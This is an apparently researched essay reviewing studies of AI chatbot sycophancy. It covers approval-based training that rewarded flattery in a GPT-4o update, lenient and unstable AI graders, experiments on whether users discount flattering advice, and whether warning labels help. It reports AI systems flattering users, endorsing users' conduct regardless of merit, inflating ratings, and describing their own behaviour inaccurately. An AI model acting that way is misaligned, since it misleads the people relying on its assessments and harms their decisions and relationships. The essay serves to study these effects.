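Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives mediocre café plans an honest 5 and sometimes a generous 7. If 60% of users approve of the 5 and 70% approve of the 7, training on approval will favour the 7. Users give their approval before any of the cafés has opened, so it isn't evidence of which score was right. Training on approval also rewards the chatbot for matching each user's opinion, which could explain why a chatbot praises the same poem more when the user likes it.

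This happened in a real product with the April 25 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI later withdrew. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought that changes to the chatbot's memory of users might also have contributed.

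None of OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and OpenAI decided to launch the update. The trial relied on users' ratings, preferences and usage, so a chatbot that had learned to win approval would do well in it. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

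More flattery probably doesn't always win more approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, which may help explain why the researchers found no rising trend among the 102 models.

Training on approval also doesn't explain every bias described above. It doesn't obviously explain why most of the essay graders were harsh, or why nearly all of them avoided the top and bottom of the scale. The judges in *OSReward* were lenient at least partly because they relied on the agents' reports. Because these biases have several causes, a user has little reason to expect the correction she learned for one kind of assessment to work for another.

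### A fixed public scale and a private, changing one

Stock analysts' bias also varied, but each analyst gave every reader the same public rating on a five-step scale. Analysts who had inflated a share's rating usually did so again. A reader could therefore learn something about an analyst's bias from past ratings and from other readers' experience.

AI assessments of the same work can change when the model is updated. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* tested models on the clock-drawing test, which doctors use to check for cognitive impairment. Drawings are scored from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or below is a warning sign. GPT-5 cleared 81% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, but the later GPT-5.4 cleared only 45%. A clinic that relied on GPT-5's warnings would have sent many more healthy patients for further tests after the upgrade.

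Small changes to the grading instructions can also change the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score the same answers several times with slightly different instructions. When GPT-4o used the letters E to A instead of the numbers 1 to 5, between 18% and 20% of its scores changed. Listing the score descriptions from best to worst changed 20% to 24%. Sunkavalli (2026) found something similar with newer models. Rewording the English grading guide considerably changed the models' ranking from harshest to most lenient, although the ranking stayed much the same in Portuguese.

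| What changes | Example | Effect on the assessment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 18 models grade the same essays from 1 to 6 | Average bias between −0.49 and +0.28 points | Rangel and Davalos |
| The version | GPT-5.4 replaces GPT-5 for clock drawings | Share of good drawings cleared falls from 81% to 45% | *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* |
| The grading instructions | GPT-4o uses letters instead of numbers | 18% to 20% of scores change | Li and colleagues |
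| The user's remark | "I wrote" the work | Feedback more positive in 79.5% of comparisons | Naveed and Fain |
| Nothing | The same judge assesses the same run again | 6% to 9% of verdicts change | Sun and colleagues |

Human graders also differ in harshness, but much less. On a comparable measure, harshness varied 8 to 15 times as much among Sunkavalli's AI graders as among trained people.

An organisation can remove much of this variation by keeping the same model, version and instructions, but the provider may withdraw that version, as happened to one of Sunkavalli's models during his study. Users of a consumer chatbot have even less control. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users accustomed to the old level of flattery had no warning that it would rise.

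### Who sees the outcomes?

Learning a correction also requires something to compare the assessments with, such as essays that people have graded. Rangel and Davalos used such essays to work out a correction that combined the scores of three AI models with the essay's length. With 25 graded essays, the corrected scores reached an agreement of 0.716 with human graders on the remaining essays. With 100, they reached 0.758, about as high as the agreement between two people. Sunkavalli detected four of the five version changes he studied by regrading a fixed set of 20 essays.

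Longer pieces of AI work take more time to check. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours on the human verdicts in *OSReward*, roughly 47 minutes for each run they kept. A company that uses AI judges for millions of runs can spare the time to check a sample, but someone who asks an agent to do one task might as well check the result herself.

The café owner has almost no results to learn from. Suppose she could rate a café's eventual success on the same 10-point scale, and the chatbot's scores were typically off by 2 points in either direction, on top of any inflation. She would need the results of about 16 cafés to estimate the inflation to within a point with 95% confidence, but she will probably open only one. If it fails, she won't know whether the plan was weaker than the chatbot said or she was unlucky. If the chatbot talks her out of a plan, she will never find out how that café would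 have done.

Many questions people ask chatbots have no outcome that could show whether the answer was right. Conlon and Schwardmann classed only seven of their 30 decisions as objective. The right amount to give to a stranger, for example, depends on what the user values, so she can't later measure how far off the advice was.

Asking the chatbot how biased it is probably won't help either. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 statements about their own behaviour, including sycophantic agreement, and grouped their answers into five broad traits. People then rated what the models wrote. The models' self-descriptions were consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. The ratings were imperfect, but reliable enough to have revealed a stronger relation if there had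 been one.

Even without seeing any outcomes, a user can infer that a chatbot tends to agree with her if it praises her plan on Monday and the opposite plan on Tuesday. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users adjust to the amount of sycophancy they are used to and are misled mainly when a chatbot exceeds it. The steady average since 2024 would make this adjustment easier. But this kind of experience would mostly teach her the direction of the bias. To correct a 7 to a 5, she also needs to know the size of the bias for her kind of question and the version she is using that day.

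## Do people discount flattering AI advice in practice?

Users can rarely measure how much a chatbot flatters them, but they might still allow for it roughly. The best evidence that they do comes from a March 2026 experiment in which Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, picked at random from a set of 30. For example, participants had to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimate a tax bill, or choose how many dull counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. Most of the decisions involved real money.

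For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards savings or towards the fund. They then either went straight to their final choice, chatted with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or chatted with one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each participant did all three, on different decisions, and didn't know which version of the chatbot they had. The ordinary chatbot took the user's side in 62% of its arguments and the more sycophantic one in 77%.

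Neither chatbot measurably pushed people who leaned in opposite directions further apart. Flattery should have that effect if it carries people away. Without a chat, the two sides' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth, and both sides moved towards the middle by nearly the same amount. After a chat with the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.03 smaller, which is indistinguishable from no change.

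The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 decisions, but the effect was at least marginally significant in only ten. It marginally widened the gap in one decision, about how much participants would pay for two bags of coffee. It narrowed the gap at least as much in moral decisions as in others. On questions with a correct answer, such as the tax bill, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after an ordinary chat than without one.

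Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect the gap. Of these experts, 82% predicted that the gap would widen, and only 10% predicted that it would narrow as much as it did. The experts had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic.

Part of the narrowing may be an artefact. Three of the decisions were yes-or-no choices, and a chat that merely confused people would make their answers more random, which would also bring the two sides closer. When the researchers used participants' certainty about the right answer instead of these choices, the narrowing fell to 0.13 but remained statistically significant. Confusion also wouldn't explain why participants became more accurate.

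### Would people who correct nothing show the same result?

Conlon and Schwardmann offer the exploratory explanation that users correct for the sycophancy they are used to, so only the extra slant of the more sycophantic chatbot swayed them.

But in their model of sycophantic advice, people who don't correct for the slant at all can also end up closer together. The table applies the model to two imaginary groups, with numbers chosen to fit the results. In each group, the two sides start 1.03 standard deviations apart. The weight is how far users move towards the advice after removing any slant they expect, with 1 meaning all the way.

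| In standard deviations, except the weight | Users who subtract the usual slant | Users who subtract nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Slant they expect | 0.44 | 0 |
| Weight they give the advice | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Actual slant of the ordinary chatbot | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Actual slant of the more sycophantic chatbot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Narrowing after the ordinary chat | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Narrowing after the more sycophantic chat | 0.03 | 0.03 |

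Both groups reproduce the experiment's results. In both columns, the more sycophantic chatbot is twice as slanted as the ordinary one. This also fits the transcripts, where the tilt towards supporting arguments was 59 percentage points for the more sycophantic chatbot and 29 for the ordinary one. Participants' choices alone therefore can't show whether they discounted the advice.

A researcher could ask users before the chat what share of the chatbot's arguments they expect to be on their side, and pay them for accurate guesses. Users who know the usual slant should say about 62%. But users may know about the slant without allowing for it, so a better test would keep the advice the same and change only what users know about how the chatbot produced it. The chatbot could write some replies after seeing the user's leaning and others without seeing it, and the researcher would tell users which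 kind they received. The researcher would then compare users who received nearly identical supportive replies. If users discount, the reply should sway them less when they know the chatbot had seen their leaning.

Another test would let people get used to the more sycophantic chatbot. Users who discount should converge by 0.22 again once they expect the larger slant, while users who don't would stay at 0.03. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend over the ten decisions, but their participants kept switching between versions without knowing it, so they had little chance to adapt.

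The researchers' main evidence for discounting is that infrequent AI users converged less, as expected if they underestimate the slant. But these users would also converge less if they gave AI advice less weight.

How much the flattery harmed users depends on whether they discount it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic advice with no advice and with more sycophantic advice, but not with impartial advice. In the table, an impartial chatbot would have narrowed the gap by 0.41 among users who subtract nothing, so for them ordinary sycophancy removed almost half of the advice's effect. Among users who discount correctly, either chatbot would have narrowed the gap by 0.22, once they knew which one they had. An ordinary chatbot can therefore help users more than no advice would, but much less than an impartial chatbot would.

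### Advice about conflicts with other people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more worrying pattern from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's replies had supported that person. Participants read either an approving or a disapproving AI reply about their imagined behaviour.

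In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that approved or disapproved. Cheng, Lee and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly so that participants' opinions could change and partly to avoid distressing them.

All participants then rated, on a 7-point scale, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the difference in ratings between the approving and the disapproving AI.

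| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, with a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The advice also affected what participants wrote to the other person. After disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approving advice.

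These effects are large, but the experiments can't show how much of them came from the flattery. The approving chatbot may have made people more self-righteous, or the disapproving one may have made them less so. Cheng and colleagues had no group without advice, and they left out neutral replies because people often took them as approval.

Even someone who discounts AI flattery perfectly should react differently to approval and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of the disputes where forum users had condemned it. Suppose AI approves of 51% of people in the wrong and 90% of people in the right, and that half of the people who ask are in the right. A user who knows these rates would be 64% sure she was in the right after approval and 17% sure after disapproval. A user who thinks AI approves of only 10% of people in the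 wrong would be 90% sure after approval and 10% sure after disapproval. Both users respond to the advice, so a response alone doesn't show that people underestimate the flattery. The size of the response might, but the 7-point ratings don't convert into probabilities.

The experiment with labelled replies comes closer to a test of discounting. Some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had, but the text was the same. AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, so someone who knew this should have given the AI's approval less weight. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but it changed their views of the dispute about as much. They seem to have distrusted AI in general without allowing for its tendency to approve, although an experiment of this size could have missed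 a modest difference.

Sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective, as one would expect if people who suspect bias discount the advice at least a little. But the researchers didn't control these perceptions, and some participants may have called the advice objective because they liked it. Many used "fair" or "honest" to describe chatbots that only repeated their views.

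### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

True information can also mislead users who don't know how the AI selected it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this by asking 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. Participants saw the set 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot then showed them another set that fitted the rule, and they guessed again. There were three rounds in all.

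The rule was that all three numbers were even. A natural first guess is more specific, such as even numbers that increase by 2. If the next set is 8-10-12, it fits both the guess and the real rule, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. Batista and Griffiths compared five versions of the chatbot.

| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random even numbers | 29.5% |
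| Show sets that contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sets | 11.8% |
| Show sets that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no other instructions | 5.9% |

Participants found the rule five times as often with random examples as with the ordinary chatbot. That chatbot also raised their confidence about as much as chatbots told to be sycophantic.

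A simplified case shows where the false confidence comes from. Suppose a participant thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers increasing by 2" or "any three even numbers", with all numbers between 2 and 100. Only 48 sets fit the first rule, while 125,000 fit the second. If the chatbot picks a fitting set at random, 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times as likely under the first rule. A participant who assumes the chatbot picks this way will therefore become almost certain of the first rule, which is wrong. If she knows the chatbot picks sets to match her guess, 8-10-12 is equally likely under both rules, and she should stay at 50%.

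Discounting would protect this participant from false confidence, but it wouldn't help her find the rule, because the examples contain nothing that could correct her. The low discovery rates are therefore poor evidence that people fail to discount. The rise in confidence is better evidence, though participants had no particular reason to suspect the chatbot's choice of examples. Dropout rates also differed, with 16% of those who saw random sets giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses.

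Whether the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic is also debatable. A model given 2-4-6 may continue with 8-10-12 because that is the obvious next set, whatever the user has guessed. This would be just as unhelpful, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot was fitting its answer to the user's guess.

### Political opinions and emails

An AI can select its evidence more freely in political arguments. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The chatbot supported one group's opinion on gun control, challenged a second group's, and had no special instructions for a third.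 The control group talked about cats and dogs.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a supportive chatbot made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A challenging chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

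Participants viewed the supportive chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Someone who discounts advice based on these impressions will discount the criticism heavily but not the flattery. People may correct for a bias they don't report in a survey, but these answers make it harder to believe that they do so deliberately.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of facts and praise by having chatbots support or challenge participants either with or without facts. Supportive chatbots led to more extreme opinions than challenging ones only when the chatbots gave facts. Praise mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Similarly, across the 30 decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, the share of arguments on the user's side predicted the change in the gap better than the amount of flattery did.

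A one-sided choice of facts is harder for users to discount than praise because it is harder to recognise. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research in which people could often spot excessive flattery. But when an AI subtly moved towards their opinion in a neutral tone, many considered it more authentic. A user who ignores the compliments may therefore think she has corrected for the bias while still accepting the slanted evidence.

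Naveed and Fain tested their ordinary, accuracy-first and agreement-first versions of GPT-5.4-mini, plus a mildly sycophantic one, in two user studies. They found fewer effects on people's opinions and work. In the first study, 200 people discussed three proposals, such as a four-day working week, for up to seven turns each. Which version they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions. But people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who talked to the ordinary version, which had no special instructions.

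In the other study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. They had to get feedback from the AI at least twice before submitting, but the AI could not rewrite the emails. The accurate version of the AI led people to expand their drafts more than the mildly sycophantic version did. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality when scored by an AI grader that wasn't told which version people had used.

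With only about 50 people per version, these studies could easily have missed effects as small as the ones Rathje and colleagues found. They also had no group that worked without AI. Their clearest finding is that people rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, even though it was much better at keeping to correct answers under pressure. But people rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people don't want more sycophancy than they already get.

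### Why do the results differ?

The studies seem to contradict each other partly because they compared sycophantic AI with different things and measured different outcomes.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot instructed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | Choices | Opposite sides 0.22 standard deviations closer | No clear change |
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets | Political opinions | No significant increase in extremity | 2.7 points more extreme |
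| Naveed and Fain | Other versions of the chatbot | Policy opinions | No significant difference in how often opinions changed | No significant difference in how often opinions changed |
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Finding a rule | 5.9%, compared with 29.5% | 8.4% or 11.8%, compared with 29.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving AI | View of one's own conduct | Not tested separately | 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right |

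Direct tests show that the measured effect of flattery depends heavily on the comparison group. In Rathje and colleagues' figures, opinions were about 5 points more extreme after the supportive chatbot than after the challenging one. Nearly half of that difference arose because the challenging chatbot had moderated people's opinions. Comparing only those two chatbots would therefore have made the effect of flattery look almost twice as large as it was.

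*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people who either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or had no AI conversations. The neutral chatbot presented several points of view without taking sides. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one.

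Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate study of interpersonal conflicts with 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who had used sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used neutral AI. This suggests that much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may have come from the disapproving chatbot. But the study doesn't settle the question, because it didn't repeat Cheng and colleagues' measures, and blaming the other person isn't quite the same as feeling in the right.

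Sycophancy still looked harmful in some comparisons with the neutral chatbot. After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They also reported stronger intentions to follow the chatbot's advice.

Studies have also directly tested the strength of the sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann found that stronger sycophancy removed the narrowing, and Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot made opinions significantly more extreme only when it was instructed to agree. Current consumer chatbots resemble the ordinary version in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment more than the sycophantic one. But strength can't fully explain Cheng and colleagues' results, because their approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial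 systems did. Nor does it explain why Batista and Griffiths' participants did so badly with an ordinary chatbot.

In that case the information available to users may matter more. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot could do a calculation or mention a risk that the participant had overlooked, and participants could check what it said against a full description of the decision. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. In the number game, the chatbot was the only source of new examples. In a quarrel, the AI gets only the user's account, so it can't supply the other person's. This explanation fits all three results, but nobody has tested it by varying the information available to the AI and the user within one experiment.

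Conlon and Schwardmann provide a partial test of whether the type of outcome matters, because they measured confidence as well as choices. Participants became more confident that they had chosen well, even on questions with no correct answer. But the chat didn't make them significantly more confident in their initial leaning, so the extra confidence doesn't simply show that the chatbot had entrenched their views. Results conflict on whether sycophantic AI changes how people see themselves. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind over three weeks, compared with neutral AI.

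People may also find it harder to discount praise of their own conduct, because they want to believe it. None of these experiments tested this directly. The moral decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied were about things like how much money to give away, which people can change their minds about without admitting they treated someone badly. Cheng and colleagues found a smaller effect for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones, but the comparison isn't a fair test, because people already knew their own conflicts well and discussed them in a live chat, whereas they read a single reply about the imagined ones.

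A fair test would have people describe a real quarrel, then ask both them and strangers to judge it with no AI advice, neutral AI advice or sycophantic AI advice. If wanting to be in the right makes flattery harder to discount, the sycophantic advice should shift the judgments of the people in the quarrel more than those of strangers who read the same advice.

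## Does telling people about the bias help?

Experiments with human advisers show that telling people about an adviser's conflict of interest can backfire. Regulators have long used this remedy, for example with doctors who take money from drug companies. Users who underestimate a chatbot's flattery could likewise be told about it, with a label on the screen or a lesson at school.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

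In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which 147 students played advisers and estimators. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, worth between $10 and $27, and could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. For each jar, they read a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely, then saw it themselves for only about ten seconds. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and some of their estimators were told this in a note in large type.

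Cain reports the results in his doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, along with those of a second experiment. That experiment had 261 participants, and the estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
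| Coins: estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Coins: estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Coins: adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |
| Houses: adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: estimator's guess | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |
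| Houses: adviser's earnings per house | $1.86 | $2.67 | $2.98 |

In the coin experiment, advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $4.00 more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators moved an average of $7.64 away from the suggestion instead of $5.17, but that increase could be due to chance. Their errors grew significantly. They also earned about a fifth less, while the advisers earned about a quarter more, though both changes narrowly missed statistical significance.

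The warned estimators guessed $18.14 on average, almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16. This was partly luck, because people tend to undervalue jars of coins and the inflated advice offset some of that error. Even the advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested too little. The warned estimators' typical guess was still off by $6.69.

House prices have less of this problem, because people judged them fairly well from the information they had. In the second experiment, each estimator also kept the same adviser for all four houses, and the advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Warned estimators now discounted the advice significantly more than unwarned ones, yet they earned over a third less.

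Advisers also gave private estimates, which allow a rough comparison of how much they inflated their advice and how much estimators corrected for it. Without disclosure, advisers added about $31,000 to what they believed the house had sold for, and estimators took off about $11,000, or 36% of the inflation. With disclosure, advisers added about $52,000 and estimators took off about $26,000, or half. The warned estimators removed a larger share of the inflation, but the amount left over rose from about $20,000 to $26,000 because the advisers exaggerated more.

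If the advisers had still added $31,000 and the warned estimators had removed half of it, less than $16,000 would have been left and disclosure would have helped. This hypothetical is relevant to AI because a label on the screen doesn't have to affect what the chatbot writes. But the calculation may be too optimistic, since the estimators may have discounted more partly because the suggestions were so high.

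In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers may expect the reader to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate, as the evaluators do in models of communication. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) summarise the results in *The Limits of Transparency*. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down so that it wouldn't look exaggerated. The evidence on guilt was clearer, as participants judged misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first.

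In another of the 2011 experiments, people took a single piece of biased advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure. They gave it less weight if they also heard from an unbiased adviser. But they weighed the two properly only if they received both at once, knew which adviser had the conflict of interest, and could see that the biased advice was inaccurate.

Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked people to choose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser took the worse option. When these advisers recommended that option, 52% of choosers took it if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. The choosers who knew trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help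 the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

This pressure is probably weaker with a chatbot, because users have less reason to worry about offending it. Choosers were also far less likely to follow the bad advice when they learned of the conflict secretly from someone else. A warning from the company that runs a website is more like learning from someone else than like being told by the adviser.

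### Experiments in which disclosure worked

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses three examples of other research in which disclosure made advice less biased. In experiments by Koch and Schmidt, disclosure helped when advisers could build a reputation and readers received feedback on earlier advice. Church and Kuang found that it helped when readers could punish bad advisers, and Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a norm of putting the client first, as doctors do.

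Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Koch and Schmidt told advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it, so the feedback exposed them. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a bad adviser always paid a penalty if the investor asked for one. Church and Kuang acknowledge that in real life it can be hard to tell whether bad advice came from bias or bad luck. In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers knew that they were recommending the worse option, whereas the financial advisers could plausibly believe their advice was good.

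Cain and Banker argue that real conflicts of interest mostly produce unintentional bias. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely think its drug is best for the patient. If the doctor discloses those ties, the patient learns only that the doctor might be biased, which is much harder to act on than proof of a lie.

Cain is defending his own experiments, and he and Banker concede that those experiments also sometimes involved deliberate bias. Still, the objection fits much AI advice. If a chatbot rates a café plan 7 instead of 5, the café's owner has no proof of dishonesty, even if the café later fails. The successful experiments are a better guide to cases where someone can check the answer, such as a calculation or a completed software task.

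Reputation may also work better without disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020), 72 people played a game in which advisers estimated the value of two jars of coins, A and B, from photographs. An adviser earned 75 cents each time a chooser selected them, plus 50 cents if the chooser then took jar A. Choosers learned what their jar was worth, got a rough indication of the other jar's value and rated the adviser from one to five stars. An adviser with one more star than a rival was about 32 percentage points more likely to get the next job.

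The advisers showed no bias towards jar A when choosers didn't know about the 50-cent bonus, but when choosers did know, advisers valued the same jar 52 cents higher as jar A than as jar B. Given the same pair of estimates, choosers were also about 10 percentage points more likely to take jar A. The evidence that disclosure brought the bias back is only moderately strong, because in Deck and Tracy's strictest test a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

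AI companies also have reputations to protect. But the choosers in this game rated their advisers after learning what was in the jar, while chatbot users usually click thumbs-up before they know how good the advice was.

### Warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot

With AI, researchers can warn users while keeping the adviser's behaviour the same. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. The setup followed Cheng and colleagues' earlier conflict experiments. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

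One group saw no label. The other three each saw a different banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The first banner said that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second also said, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the difference from the group without a label, in standard deviations. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. A helpful label would lower people's sense of being in the right and raise their willingness to repair the relationship.

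| Outcome | AI label only | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
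| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, but neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection".

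The warnings may still have helped a little. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and they planned to conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if the confidence interval ruled out a benefit that large. The plain label and the warning about harm clearly met this test for willingness to repair the relationship. The results were inconclusive for the warning about agreement on both outcomes, and for the warning about harm on whether participants felt they were in the right.

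Any benefit was probably modest, though. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the 7-point scale, the largest effect within the confidence intervals would be 0.3 points. By comparison, in the earlier experiment on people's own conflicts, those who talked to an approving chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right than those who talked to a disapproving one.

The gap between what people thought of the chatbot and how much it influenced them is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's feeling of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. The contrast is stronger between moral trust, which fell by up to 0.18, and willingness to repair the relationship, which hardly changed.

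A more basic limitation is that all four groups used the sycophantic chatbot. With no neutral chatbot for comparison, the experiment can't show how much the flattery influenced people, and so how much a warning could have helped. In a separate study of interpersonal conflicts by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people who had used sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than people who had used neutral AI. If flattery also had little effect in the labelling experiment, even a perfect warning could not have changed people's answers much.

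Ibrahim and colleagues report that their findings are similar to those of Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), where warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions. This makes it less likely that warnings fail only in personal quarrels, where people obviously want to be in the right.

Some lawmakers are relying on labels. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B (2025–2026 session), which would ban AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. The California law took effect in January 2026, according to the blog post *The Yes-Machine Problem* (2026).

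Recent proposals focus on telling users that a chatbot is AI, but this label changed nothing in the experiment. The label can still prevent people from mistaking a chatbot for a person. The experiment didn't test that, because people who sign up to talk to a chatbot presumably know what it is.

### Lessons and disclaimers

A short lesson may not help either, even though it can explain more than a banner. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They followed the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the lesson did not significantly reduce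 this. But it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations, according to a University of Warwick summary of the study.

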